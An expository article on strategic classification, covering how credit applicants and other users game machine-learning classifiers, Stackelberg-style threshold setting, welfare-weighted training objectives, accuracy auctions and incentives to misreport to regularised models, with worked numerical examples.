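# Strategic users of machine-learning platforms, the objectives designers set, and the limits of strategy-robust training

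## How users game a classifier: the basic model

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning that deals with people who change what a model sees about them to get a better decision. The platform is the organisation that trains the model and acts on its predictions, such as a bank, an employer, a university or a benefits office. Its users are the people it makes decisions about. In the usual account, the platform wants to decide correctly, while users want the loan or the job whether or not they would turn out to deserve it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modelled this conflict as a game, and most later work in the field starts from that model.

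### Features, labels and a threshold

A lender wants to know whether each loan applicant will repay. It has a record of the applicant's income, debts, missed payments, and the age of their oldest account. These recorded facts are the features, which together are written x. The label, y, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The lender cannot see y when it decides, so it uses data on earlier borrowers, whose features and outcomes it knows, to fit a model that turns features into a score. It then picks a decision threshold and lends to everyone who scores at or above it. The score and threshold together make a classifier, a rule h that maps x to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

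Staff at the US Federal Reserve built a scoring model of this kind from a sample of about 300,000 credit records. They chose its features from 312 candidates and counted a borrower as bad if any account fell 90 or more days behind within eighteen months. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, used the model to measure a trick called piggybacking. American cardholders can add an "authorized user" to an account, who may spend on it without owing anything. The account's full history appears on that person's credit record. In 2007 companies began selling authorized-user status. A customer paid a fee, and a stranger with an old and well-kept account added the customer to it without sharing the card or account number. This changed the customer's features without making the customer more likely to repay.

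Avery and colleagues simulated the purchase for 232,467 people, giving each of them an account opened in 1987 with a $15,000 limit and no missed payments. On a scale from 0 to 100 the average score rose by 6.9 points. For people with two accounts or fewer of their own it rose from 44.6 to 64.0, and more than a quarter of the 56,000 or so subprime borrowers crossed the line into the next category up. (The simulated account was a very good one, at the 90th percentile for both age and limit, so these figures are nearer to the most that a customer could buy than to a typical result.)

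Users game a classifier when they change their features without changing their label, which is also called manipulation or piggybacking. This differs from improvement, where the change in features also changes the label. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey by Podimata (2025), gives the example of a student who games class rank by switching schools and one who improves by studying more. The basic model treats every change in features as gaming.

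A milder form of piggybacking happens within families, and there is some evidence on how those borrowers repay. Money (2026) reported on a study in which researchers from Rice and Wisconsin-Madison followed credit records over sixteen years. Young adults whose relatives had made them authorized users had scores about 30 points higher than others their age. They were also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall into serious arrears than people who had reached the same score unaided. The gap is small, but it means that the same score now covers two levels of risk, which a lender who looks only at the score cannot tell apart.

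Economists described the general problem long before machine-learning researchers studied it. Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If an admissions office used this number, parents would soon buy books just to raise it, without reading them.

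### The order of play

The game has four steps.

1. The platform commits to a rule h and publishes it.
2. Each user looks at h and at their own features x.
3. The user stays at x or moves to new features x', and pays a manipulation cost c(x, x') for the move.
4. The platform applies h to x'. Its decision is correct if h(x') equals the user's label y, which has not changed.

The manipulation cost covers money, time and effort. Some authors make it proportional to the distance between x and x'. Others, Hardt and colleagues among them, work with costs that come from the price of each position: going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra fifty books cost. Users weigh this against the benefit of a positive decision. In the notation of Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, so a user who moves to x' ends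 up with

h(x') − c(x, x').

The x' that makes this quantity largest is the user's best response. Someone whom the rule already accepts does nothing. Someone whom it rejects looks for the cheapest features that would get them in, and moves there if the cost is below 1. (Hardt and colleagues count rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so in their paper the limit is 2. Only the units differ.)

When a classifier uses several features, users must also choose how to raise their score. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a lender that scores income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant is one point short of the threshold. Closing the gap would cost 0.8 by earning more, 0.6 by earning the credential, 0.3 by inflating the income figure and 0.2 by misstating assets. If nobody checks, the applicant misstates assets. For each point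 of shortfall, the cost is the unit cost of changing the feature divided by the weight the rule puts on it, so a heavier weight makes a feature easier to exploit. This is why the usual advice is to give a predictive but easily faked feature less weight or drop it, even though doing so hurts honest applicants.

Ordinary training looks for the rule that maximises the probability that h(x) = y. In the standard strategic model the platform maximises the probability that

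h(x') = y.

Because x' depends on h, each rule the platform considers has its own set of moved features. Past records show at best how people responded to some earlier rule. A platform might also want profit or fairness as well as accuracy, and those goals lead to other choices of h.

### A worked example

Suppose the lender summarizes each applicant in a single score x between 0 and 1, with applicants spread evenly over that range. Before anyone games the score, an applicant with score x is qualified, meaning they would repay, with probability x. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 5 per unit. A rise of 0.2 costs 1, which uses up the whole benefit, so no applicant will raise their score by more than that.

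Start with no gaming. If the lender accepts everyone whose original score is above t, it is right about a share x of the applicants at each score above t, and about a share 1 − x at each score below it. Adding these up over the whole range gives

accuracy = 1/2 + t − t².

This is largest at t = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. Even the best rule gets a quarter of applicants wrong, because the score gives only a probability of repayment.

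If users can respond to a published threshold of 0.5, an applicant at 0.4 gives up 0.5 to reach it and comes out ahead. An applicant at 0.3 would give up 1, for no net gain. So everyone who started above 0.3 gets in, and putting t = 0.3 into the formula gives an accuracy of 0.71. The drop in accuracy comes entirely from the fifth of applicants who started between 0.3 and 0.5. On average 40% of them are qualified, so the lender was right about 60% of this group when it rejected them all and is right about 40% now that it accepts them all.

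The lender can correct for gaming by raising the threshold by the distance users can travel. If it publishes a threshold of 0.7, applicants who started above 0.5 find it worthwhile to reach it and the others do not. The lender accepts exactly the borrowers it would have chosen without gaming, and accuracy returns to 0.75. But applicants who started between 0.5 and 0.7 used to get in at no cost and now have to pay. An applicant who started at 0.6 pays 0.5, and one who started just above 0.5 pays nearly the full value of the loan.

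| Published threshold | Users respond? | Original scores that get in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | above 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | yes | above 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | yes | above 0.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | yes | above 0.5 | 0.75 |

The upward shift holds more generally. Milli and colleagues proved that a platform seeking accuracy never gains by accepting users whose probability of being qualified is below 0.5, the best cut-off without gaming, and that accuracy rises with the threshold up to some optimum and falls after it. Their proof assumes that users face higher costs to reach features associated with a higher chance of a good label, and no cost to look worse.

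The complete recovery to 0.75 is more fragile because it depends on every user facing the same cost of gaming. Gaming then shifts applicants' scores without changing their order in a way that matters. If half the applicants could not game, the lender's best threshold would be 0.6, which is too strict for that half and too lax for the other, and the lender would get 0.74.

### Why it pays to move first

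Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, going first is an advantage when the leader can predict the response, because it can choose the move that leads to the best outcome for itself. In strategic classification, the platform is the leader. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the rule that works best for the platform once users have given their best response. In the example, that rule is the threshold of 0.7.

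A lender that only reacts to its latest data does worse. If it publishes a threshold of 0.5, a fifth of all applicants end up at exactly 0.5. Its records show that only 40% of them are qualified, so it refits the model and raises the threshold just enough to reject them. Users then aim for the new threshold, a group forms there, and the lender raises it again. This repeats until the threshold reaches 0.6. The applicants at 0.6 started between 0.4 and 0.6, and half of them are qualified, so the lender gains nothing by rejecting them and stops. Accuracy stays at 0.74. The gap from 0.75 is tiny in this example, but refitting on the latest data would not close it. To do that, the lender has to work out how users would respond to a threshold it has not yet tried.

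To lead, the platform must reveal its rule. It could instead keep the rule secret, as credit scorers often have. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because rules leak, outsiders can infer a good deal about them from decisions, and regulation requires openness in some public applications. They therefore assume that users know the rule fully. Podimata notes that real applicants rarely do, and the assumption is best read as the hard case for the platform.

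The order of play can also be reversed. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the spammers effectively lead, and they do best by anticipating how the filter will retrain. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to detect a shortage, and returning once fares had risen. Zrnic and colleagues also show that with logistic regression, a common method for turning features into a probability, both sides can prefer that users lead. The standard model leaves this out by assuming that users respond immediately and fully to a fixed rule.

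### Gaming and adversarial attack

Gaming a classifier differs from an adversarial attack, which machine-learning researchers have worried about for longer. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input to make the model give any wrong answer, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains, the model's owner loses. Users who game a lender want the loan, whether or not approving it is the correct decision. When a qualified applicant takes steps to get over the threshold, the lender makes a correct decision as a result.

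In the worked example, an attacker might know every label and be able to shift any applicant's score by up to 0.2 in either direction. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would raise the scores of unqualified applicants who started between 0.3 and 0.5, as gaming does. The attacker would also lower the scores of qualified applicants who started between 0.5 and 0.7, a change no applicant would choose to make. Accuracy would fall to 0.51, compared with 0.71 under gaming.

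A platform that prepares for attackers when it faces self-interested users therefore gives up accuracy for protection it does not need. Ehrenberg and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. A model trained in the ordinary way classified 93.1% of untouched images correctly. A model trained to withstand the worst possible attack classified 79.8% of the same images correctly, and 45.5% under such an attack. Against opponents who each wanted one particular wrong answer, this second model averaged 69.9%. The percentages do not carry over to loan files, which are very different from pictures of animals and vehicles, but the reason for the loss still applies.

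Assumptions about what users want therefore help the platform if they are correct. The standard model assumes that users want a positive classification "irrespective of their true label", in the words of *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023). This is plausible for loans, but Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, object that it is a narrow view of people's interests in general. They study settings in which users and the platform want the same thing. Someone who edits their profile on a music service to get better song recommendations is also changing their features strategically, but hopes the model will classify them correctly.

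## What changes when the training objective reflects the platform's priorities

The lender in the worked example trained for plain accuracy, so it treated turning away someone who would have repaid as just as bad as lending to someone who would not, and it weighted every applicant equally. Few real lenders see things this way, since a default can cost several times the interest on a good loan. Designers decide which mistakes count, and how much, when they choose the training objective, which is the quantity that training maximises or minimises. Because users respond to the trained rule, a platform with other priorities will see different behaviour from the same people.

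### Accuracy as a welfare function

Economists judge outcomes for a whole population with a social welfare function, which adds up how well each person does and may give some people more weight than others. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy is a function of this kind. They write welfare as the average over all users of

w(x) · u(x, y; π),

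where π is the policy that decides who gets what, u is the benefit to a user with features x and label y, and w(x) is the weight that a planner gives to that user. Let u be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be 1 for everybody. The average is then the model's accuracy.

Training for accuracy assumes that users benefit from correct predictions, that they all benefit equally, that nothing matters except whether the prediction is right or wrong, that the platform acts directly on the prediction, and that every user has the same weight. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that trains a model to predict which students extra teaching will help to pass an exit exam. A more accurate model produces more passes, but training for accuracy ignores which students get the help and how much a pass is worth to each of them. It also doesn't account for students who turn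 down the place or who have learned to look like good candidates.

The argument fits some settings better than others. A patient wants a correct diagnosis. A loan applicant who will default wants the loan anyway, which is where strategic classification starts, so a lender's accuracy is a poor measure of its applicants' welfare. What survives in the lending case is a weaker claim: equal weights are still a choice, and somebody made it. (Rosenfeld and Xu also concede that welfare economics has troubles of its own, such as how to measure and compare benefits across people.)

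The simplest alternative to maximising accuracy is to weight each user by v, the value of a correct prediction to that user, and maximise the total v of the users for whom the model is correct. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 to each of nine patients and 20 to a tenth. A model that diagnoses only the nine correctly has an accuracy of 90% and a total benefit of 9. A model that diagnoses the tenth and four of the others correctly has an accuracy of 50% and a total benefit of 24.

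### Unequal costs in the lending example

A platform can also weight the kinds of error. Suppose the lender gains g from each loan that the borrower repays, loses l on each loan that goes bad, and neither gains nor loses when it refuses someone. An applicant whose chance of repaying is x is then worth gx − l(1 − x) on average, so the lender wants to accept when

x ≥ l/(g + l).

When g and l are equal, the cut-off is still 0.5. A strict lender that loses 3 on a bad loan and gains 1 on a good one wants only applicants at 0.75 or above. A lenient lender that loses 1 and gains 3 wants all applicants at 0.25 or above.

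Users still gain 1 from a loan and lose 5 for each unit they add to their score, so they will still raise it by at most 0.2. Each lender corrects for this as before, by adding 0.2 to the cut-off it wants.

| Loss on a bad loan, gain on a good one | Cut-off the lender wants | Threshold it publishes | Who pays to get in | Share of them who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | those between 0.75 and 0.95 | 85% |
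| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | those between 0.50 and 0.70 | 60% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | those between 0.25 and 0.45 | 35% |

In all three cases a fifth of applicants manipulate, and they spend the same amount in total, but the three groups do not overlap. An applicant who starts at 0.6 gets the lenient lender's loan without spending anything and spends 0.5 to satisfy the lender that weights errors equally. The same applicant would have to spend 1.75 to satisfy the strict lender, and so does not try. Most of the people who game the strict lender's rule would have repaid, while most of those who game the lenient lender's rule would not.

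Training for accuracy would cost the strict lender all its profit. It would publish a threshold of 0.7 and lend to everyone who started above 0.5, and its gains and losses would each come to 0.375 per applicant. A threshold of 0.95 earns it 0.125 per applicant, even though accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.69. Gaming also hurts this lender more than it hurt the one that cared about accuracy. If the strict lender published 0.75 and ignored how applicants would respond, it would earn 0.045 per applicant, a little over a third of what it could have earned.

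When bad loans are very costly, the lender can't fully correct for gaming by raising the threshold. Scores stop at 1, and a threshold of 1 still lets in everybody who started above 0.8. That cut-off is too low for a lender that loses more than four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. Once the loss is more than nine times the gain, the lender does best to stop lending, because one in ten of the people it lets in will default. Without gaming, the same lender could still lend profitably to applicants with the highest scores.

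### Profit, quotas and penalties

Many platforms earn money from their users' choices. An online shop's model picks which products to display, but the shop is paid only when someone buys. Rosenfeld and Xu write the objective of such a platform as its average revenue from users' choices, which depend on the model. They warn that a platform can raise this figure without making anyone better off, for example by encouraging people to use or buy too much.

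Capacity is another priority that accuracy leaves out. If applicants raise their scores, a university with 500 places has to raise its cutoff, so each applicant's best response depends on what the others do. The standard model has no such link between users. It rewards correct decisions without limiting how many users can be accepted, although the field's usual examples (loans, jobs, university places) all involve a limited supply.

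Designers usually add fairness to training as a constraint or a penalty, for example by penalising any difference in acceptance rates between two groups. Rosenfeld and Xu object that this lets policymakers choose what to equalise but not how to trade equality against the total benefit. Manipulation can also undo a fairness constraint after training, as a later section explains.

A platform can also express its priorities through regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective, normally to keep the model simple so that it works on new data. Many different models are often about equally accurate, and the penalty determines which one training picks. *Strategic ML*, a conference tutorial (Rosenfeld, 2024), proposes using the penalty for social aims as well. In one experiment, penalising the costs that qualified users incurred halved those costs with no loss of accuracy.

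In the lending example, suppose the lender could compute the same score from a second set of records, which cost applicants 10 per unit to change instead of 5. Applicants could then raise their scores by only 0.1, so the lender would publish a cutoff of 0.6 instead of 0.7. It would lend to the same people as before, everyone who started above 0.5, but only a tenth of applicants would have to pay to qualify, and applicants' total spending would halve. A lender that considered only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second set of records.

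### Asking users what a correct prediction is worth

A lender can read its own losses from its accounts, but a platform that wants to weight users by how much they benefit from a correct prediction does not know those benefits, and users have a reason to exaggerate them. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) shows that if the platform asks users how much they benefit, everybody reports the maximum, all the weights come out equal, and the platform is back to training for plain accuracy.

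Sadi and colleagues propose an auction that the platform holds once, before choosing a model. Each person in the training sample bids for a correct prediction, and the platform trains the model with the bids as weights. They proved that raising a bid can never turn that bidder's correct prediction into a wrong one. Myerson's lemma, a classic result in auction theory, then gives payments that make honest bidding each person's best strategy, whatever the others do. A bidder who gets a correct prediction pays the smallest bid that would have secured it, which is nothing if a bid of zero would have been enough. Bidders whom the model gets wrong also pay nothing. After training, the platform applies the model to new users without asking them for bids or money.

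In a linear model with a large training sample, very few people pay, because one person's weight hardly moves the decision boundary and only people very close to it can change their own prediction. A larger sample puts more people near the boundary, but it also shrinks the distance at which a single bid matters. The two effects cancel, so the expected total of payments stays below a fixed limit however large the sample grows. With k-nearest neighbours, which classifies people by the labels of the most similar examples, total payments instead grow in proportion to the sample if some labels are noisy.

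Sadi and colleagues tested the idea on a model that predicts income from American survey data. They had no record of what a correct prediction was worth to anyone, so they made up values. When the values depended on the hours a person worked, training on them raised total benefit by up to 5% compared with training for accuracy, usually with a small loss of accuracy. When the values depended on the label itself, benefit rose by as much as 23% and accuracy fell by 21%. At most 20 people paid. Because the values were made up, the percentages depend on how much the researchers let them differ between users, and nobody yet knows how much real values differ.

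The paper acknowledges ethical problems. Poorer users may be unable to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them, and a handful of people pay for a model that benefits everyone. The platform could cover the payments itself. The method also needs users who want the model to be right, so it would not suit a lender, whose least creditworthy applicants would bid for incorrect predictions.

### How this differs from strategic classification

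Rosenfeld's tutorial lists thirteen assumptions of the standard model, including that the "system cares only for accuracy" and that users always want positive outcomes. The table compares the standard model with the wider problem, in which the platform may have any objective.

| | Standard strategic classification | The wider problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform optimises | accuracy after users have responded | any objective it chooses, such as profit, weighted errors, users' welfare, or accuracy within a fairness limit |
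| What users want | a positive decision | whatever benefits them, which may be a positive decision, a correct one or a model that suits them better |
| What users change | their features, at a cost, while the label stays the same | features, labels, the data or values they report, or whether they take part |
| When they change it | after the platform publishes its rule | before, during or after training |

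The strict lender differs from the standard model in only one row, what it optimises. The accuracy auction differs in every row. The platform wants to maximise welfare, and users want correct predictions and could misreport their values before the model exists.

The wider problem has no settled name. Rosenfeld uses "strategic ML" and "strategic learning", and presents most of the work as strategic classification with one assumption or another relaxed. In a survey, Podimata calls the field "incentive-aware machine learning". Researchers who study models that change the data they predict, for whatever reason, use the term "performative prediction". Some of these researchers would count the strict lender as ordinary strategic classification, but whether they are right makes no substantive difference.

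### Users who want the model to be right

Levanon and Rosenfeld generalised the users' side of the game. Instead of h(x') − c(x, x'), a user in their model maximises

ũ(x', z) − c(x, x').

Here z is information that the user has but the platform lacks when it makes the decision, and ũ is the benefit that the user expects from x', perhaps mistakenly. If ũ rewards a positive decision, the formula reduces to the standard model. If ũ rewards a wrong decision, the users are adversarial attackers. If z is an error in the user's understanding of the decision rule, the formula describes a user who only partly knows the rule. The platform still wants accuracy in every case, so this model broadens only the users' goals.

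In the new case, users also want accuracy. Levanon and Rosenfeld call incentives aligned if some rule makes no more mistakes after users change their features than the best rule would make if nobody changed them. Suppose each user has a fairly good idea of their own label. Those who see that the model would misclassify them change their features to cross the decision boundary, which gives the platform information it did not have. The platform therefore benefits from explaining its model clearly, whereas a lender that does so also helps people game it.

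Even with alignment, a standard training method breaks down when users are strategic. Support vector machines and similar methods choose between rules by their margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. A wide margin suggests that a rule will work on new data. The obvious way to account for strategic users is to move every example to its best response and then measure the margin. But users move no farther than they need to, so those who move stop at the boundary. If even one user moves, the margin is zero, so training can't use it to choose between rules that make anyone move.

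The hinge loss, which these methods minimise in practice, has a similar fault. It depends on how far an example lies from the boundary, so it is the same for a user who took one small step as for a user who moved as far as was worthwhile, because both end up on the boundary. Levanon and Rosenfeld fix this by measuring distance from where users started, which gives the strategic hinge loss covered in a later section. The fault occurs in the standard model as well as with aligned users, and it affects anyone who simply plugs predicted responses into an existing training method.

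They tested their remedy on a dataset of 290 shoppers, each of whom had rated 40 of 300 coats. Simulated users adjusted their profiles so that the model would give the right answer on coats they already knew. When users had 24 coats to go on and used the same kind of loss function as the platform to adjust their profiles, the new loss improved accuracy by 6.4% over the ordinary hinge loss. For users with a different kind of loss function, the gain levelled off at about 3.8%. Even the model trained in the ordinary way did better when users adjusted their profiles than when they didn't. The ratings came from real people but the adjustments were simulated, so the experiment shows that alignment can help, but not whether real shoppers would make the effort to adjust their profiles.

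### A separate weight for each kind of behaviour

A platform may also care how users get accepted. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models a college that admits everyone whose exam score reaches a threshold θ. Unqualified applicants either study or cheat by hiring someone to sit the exam. They know what each option would cost them and the distribution of scores among qualified and unqualified people, but not what score they will get. The college knows only the distribution of costs across applicants.

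An applicant who cheats gets a score typical of a qualified person, but the college catches a share ε of cheats and rejects them. Studying makes an applicant qualified with probability q. Otherwise, it raises the score somewhat but leaves the label unchanged. The college gains u from each qualified student it admits and loses u on each unqualified one.

Write Û(θ) for what the college would earn if nobody responded to its threshold, and U(θ) for what it earns when they do. With α as the share of applicants who are qualified at the start,

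U(θ) − Û(θ) = u(1 − α)(φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃).

- φ₁ is the gain from successful study. It has two parts, because an applicant who would have cost the college u if admitted now earns it u.
- φ₂ is the loss from failed study. These applicants are still unqualified, but their better scores get more of them in.
- φ₃ is the loss from cheating. It measures how much more often cheats get in than they would have with their own scores, after allowing for those whom the college catches. If it catches enough of them, the term turns negative.

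A college that only wants to maximise its earnings gives the three terms equal weight. Xie and colleagues give them separate weights, k₁, k₂ and k₃, and treat each as a preference about what applicants do. A college with a high k₁ wants to encourage study. One with a high k₂ wants to avoid admitting people whose studying failed, and one with a high k₃ wants to avoid losses from cheating.

Raising k₁ always lowers the threshold. Raising k₂ raises it, provided that no more than half of applicants are qualified. Raising k₃ lowers it when the college is good at catching cheats, and otherwise can raise or lower it. A lower threshold can reduce cheating, because when the threshold is so high that almost nobody gets in, studying hardly helps and loses its advantage over cheating. When q + ε is at least 1, the share of unqualified applicants who cheat rises steadily with the threshold. When q + ε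 is less than 1, the share rises to a peak and then falls, so a college whose threshold is already above the peak can reduce cheating by raising it.

Xie and colleagues applied the model to American credit scores, using simulated behaviour and real score distributions for each racial group. They assumed that improvement succeeds 30% of the time and that the lender catches half of manipulators. The results below are for white and Black applicants, with a separate threshold for each group. The last column is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates among qualified people.

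| Lender's rule | Manipulation among the unqualified (white, Black) | Lender's payoff (white, Black) | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores responses | 33%, 51% | 0.698, 0.171 | 0.136 |
| anticipates them, equal weights | 21%, 28% | 0.704, 0.203 | 0.055 |
| anticipates them, k₁ half as high again | 14%, 16% | 0.701, 0.189 | 0.028 |

Most of the gain in fairness comes from anticipating applicants' responses, which also raises the lender's payoff. Putting extra weight on improvement then reduces the lender's payoff by 0.4% for white applicants and about 7% for Black applicants. Some loss is unavoidable because the lender's real earnings still follow the equal-weight formula. For this reason, the paper compares the changed weights to a form of regularisation.

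The model may overstate how easily improvement can replace manipulation. In it, every unqualified applicant either manipulates or improves, so less manipulation always means more improvement, and nobody gives up. A real lender would also have to find out how often improvement succeeds, how often the lender catches manipulators, and what improvement and manipulation each cost applicants. Xie and colleagues suggest controlled experiments to measure these but admit they would be expensive.

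### Can weighted accuracy express every objective?

For decades, machine learning has had methods that treat some errors as worse than others. A sceptic might say that a platform's priorities are just weights on users or errors, and that the wider problem is ordinary strategic classification with those weights added.

The sceptic is right for a large class of objectives. Suppose the platform's payoff depends only on its decision and the user's label. It gets A₁ for accepting a qualified user and A₀ for rejecting one, and B₁ for rejecting an unqualified user and B₀ for accepting one. A correct decision is then worth A₁ − A₀ more than a wrong one for a qualified user, and B₁ − B₀ more for an unqualified user. If labels are fixed and neither difference is negative, the rule with the highest payoff also has the highest accuracy weighted by these differences. For the strict lender, the weights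 are 1 and 3. The weights can also vary from user to user, as with the ten patients. The result still holds when users game the rule, because the weights depend on the user and the label, not on the features the user ends up with.

The equivalence fails when the objective includes something besides decisions. The lender with two sets of records made the same decisions with either, but its applicants paid twice as much under one as under the other. Two rules that decide every case the same way have the same weighted accuracy, so no weights could lead the lender to the one that was cheaper for applicants. Quotas and fairness constraints are a partial exception. They apply to groups rather than individuals. Often some set of weights would reproduce the constrained rule, but the platform has to solve the original problem to find those weights, and they shift when users respond.

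Training with unequal weights fails in practice when the platform does not know the weights. Rosenfeld and Xu make this point in reply to the sceptic, and the accuracy auction supports it. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that once the platform has honest values, the rest is ordinary training with unequal weights. The hard part is getting honest values from people who know how the platform will use their answers.

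The sharpest failure comes when users' responses change their labels. Accuracy is the share of accepted users who are qualified plus the share of rejected users who are not, each counted out of the whole population. This can be rewritten as

accuracy = share of users who are unqualified + good acceptances − bad acceptances.

A lender that gains 1 on each loan to a qualified applicant and loses 1 on each loan to an unqualified one will choose the same rule whether it pursues accuracy or profit if labels are fixed, because the share of applicants who are unqualified is then constant. But when people decide whether to become qualified after seeing the rule, the platform can raise its accuracy by discouraging them from becoming qualified.

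Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, gives an example in which a platform can increase its accuracy by discouraging compliance. People choose whether to comply with a standard, at a cost that differs from person to person, and a good classification is worth 5 to them. Compliers score 1 on average and the others 0, with a good deal of overlap. The best rule that accepts high scorers accepts everyone above −0.1. About 81% of people comply, and the rule's accuracy is 0.787. A rule that accepts only people who score below −1.4 has an accuracy of 0.801. Complying makes a good classification less likely under this rule, so only 13% of people comply, and the platform classifies most people correctly by rejecting nearly everyone. A lender that gained 1 on each complier it accepted and lost 1 on each non-complier would make 0.60 per person with the first rule and lose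 0.07 with the second.

*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) shows that a platform never gains by discouraging compliance if its objective meets two conditions. Whichever decision the platform makes, it must do at least as well if the user has complied, and it must not prefer wrong decisions about both compliers and non-compliers. Maximizing accuracy violates the first condition, because rejecting a non-complier counts as a success and rejecting a complier counts as a failure. The profit-seeking lender meets both conditions, because its payoff from a rejected applicant is zero whether or not the applicant complied.

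They also consider a platform that wants as many people as possible to comply and does not care how it classifies them. Its payoffs A₁ and A₀ are both 1, and B₁ and B₀ are both 0. Errors therefore have zero weight, and with fixed labels every rule would be equally good. With responsive labels, the single best threshold is the score that is equally common among compliers and non-compliers. In Penn's example, this threshold is 0.5, which raises compliance to 88% and lowers accuracy to 0.69.

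## Users who shape the data a model learns from

In most of the examples so far, users respond to a rule that already exists. People can also act earlier, while the platform is still collecting the data it will use to learn a rule. They may hide a habit from a website, edit a dataset before handing it over, or choose not to "like" a song they enjoy because of what a streaming service would infer from it. These users have to predict what the platform will learn from their data, which depends on the objective it trains its model on.

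### Lying to a platform that wants to help

*The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) shows that a common feature of statistical methods can make a user better off lying, even when the platform's objective is exactly the same as the user's.

In their model, a platform chooses an action on a user's behalf, such as the dose of a drug. The user has one yes-or-no feature x, say 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, which the platform knows only from the user's report r. The ideal dose is β₀ for non-smokers and β₀ + β₁ for smokers, and the user loses the square of the distance between the dose and the ideal. Nobody knows β₀ or β₁. The platform has one observation y₀ from another non-smoker and one observation y₁ from another smoker, each equal to the ideal dose plus random noise that averages zero. It chooses b₀ and b₁ to minimise

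(y₀ − b₀)² + (y₁ − b₀ − b₁)² + C(b₁),

and gives the user a dose of b₀ + b₁r. The user reports without having seen the observations or the fitted model.

The last term, C(b₁), is a regularisation penalty, which keeps the model simple. It equals c₀ whenever b₁ is not zero, plus c₁ times the absolute value of b₁. The second part on its own gives LASSO, a standard method for regression with many features. Without a penalty, the model would fit both observations exactly, including their noise. With one, the platform performs what statisticians call variable selection. It uses smoking only if y₀ and y₁ are at least √(c₁² + 2c₀) apart. Otherwise it drops the feature and gives everybody the average of the two observations.

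Noise alone does not make lying worthwhile. Without a penalty, someone who reports r gets y_r. An honest smoker's expected loss is the variance of the noise, σ². A smoker who claims not to smoke gets y₀, which is just as noisy and off by β₁ on average, so the expected loss is σ² + β₁².

Selection alone does not make lying worthwhile either. Suppose the observations contain no noise. If the platform drops smoking from its model, the user's report changes nothing. If the platform keeps that variable, the penalty may pull the two doses towards each other but never past each other, so the honest report still gets the closer dose.

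A user can benefit from lying when both are present. Suppose the ideal dose is 10 for non-smokers and 11 for smokers. Each observation is 1 too low with probability 3/4 and 3 too high with probability 1/4. Let c₀ be 8 and c₁ be 0, so the platform uses smoking status only if the observations differ by at least 4.

| Non-smoker's observation | Smoker's observation | Probability | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
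| 9 | 10 | 9/16 | 9.5 for everyone |
| 13 | 14 | 1/16 | 13.5 for everyone |
| 13 | 10 | 3/16 | 11.5 for everyone |
| 9 | 14 | 3/16 | 9 if the user reports not smoking, 14 if smoking |

The report matters only in the last row. An honest smoker gets 14 there, which is 3 too high and gives a loss of 9. A smoker who lies gets 9, which is 2 too low and gives a loss of 4. Over all four rows, lying cuts the smoker's expected loss from 3.39 to 2.45. Without the penalty, lying would have raised the loss from 3 to 4. Non-smokers have no reason to lie, since 9 is much closer to their ideal than 14.

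Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where winning suggests that the bidder has overestimated the prize. Here, if the platform uses smoking at all, that suggests noise has exaggerated smoking's effect. The true difference between the groups is 1, but the platform only ever acts on a difference of 5. A smoker who understands this can offset the exaggeration by lying.

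The example depends on skewed noise. In the last row, the smoker's observation is off by 3 and the non-smoker's by 1, so the wrong group's dose is the better one. If the noise is symmetric, a gap of a given size is equally likely to come from an error in either observation, and Eliaz and Spiegler proved that honesty is always best in that case. Without a penalty, honesty also depends on the platform having equally many observations of each group. With one smoker and a thousand non-smokers in the sample, a smoker might prefer a precise estimate of a slightly wrong dose to a very noisy estimate of the right one.

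More data does not remove the incentive to lie if the penalty grows in proportion to the sample size. With the numbers above, lying remains the better choice for any β₁ below 8/7, however large the sample, but the incentive becomes extremely weak. The average observations for the two groups settle about 1 apart, well short of 4, so the platform almost never uses smoking and the report almost never matters. Even a tiny disadvantage to lying would then keep the smoker honest. In practice, statisticians also relax the penalty as data accumulate, and whether they do so fast enough to restore honesty is an open question in the paper.

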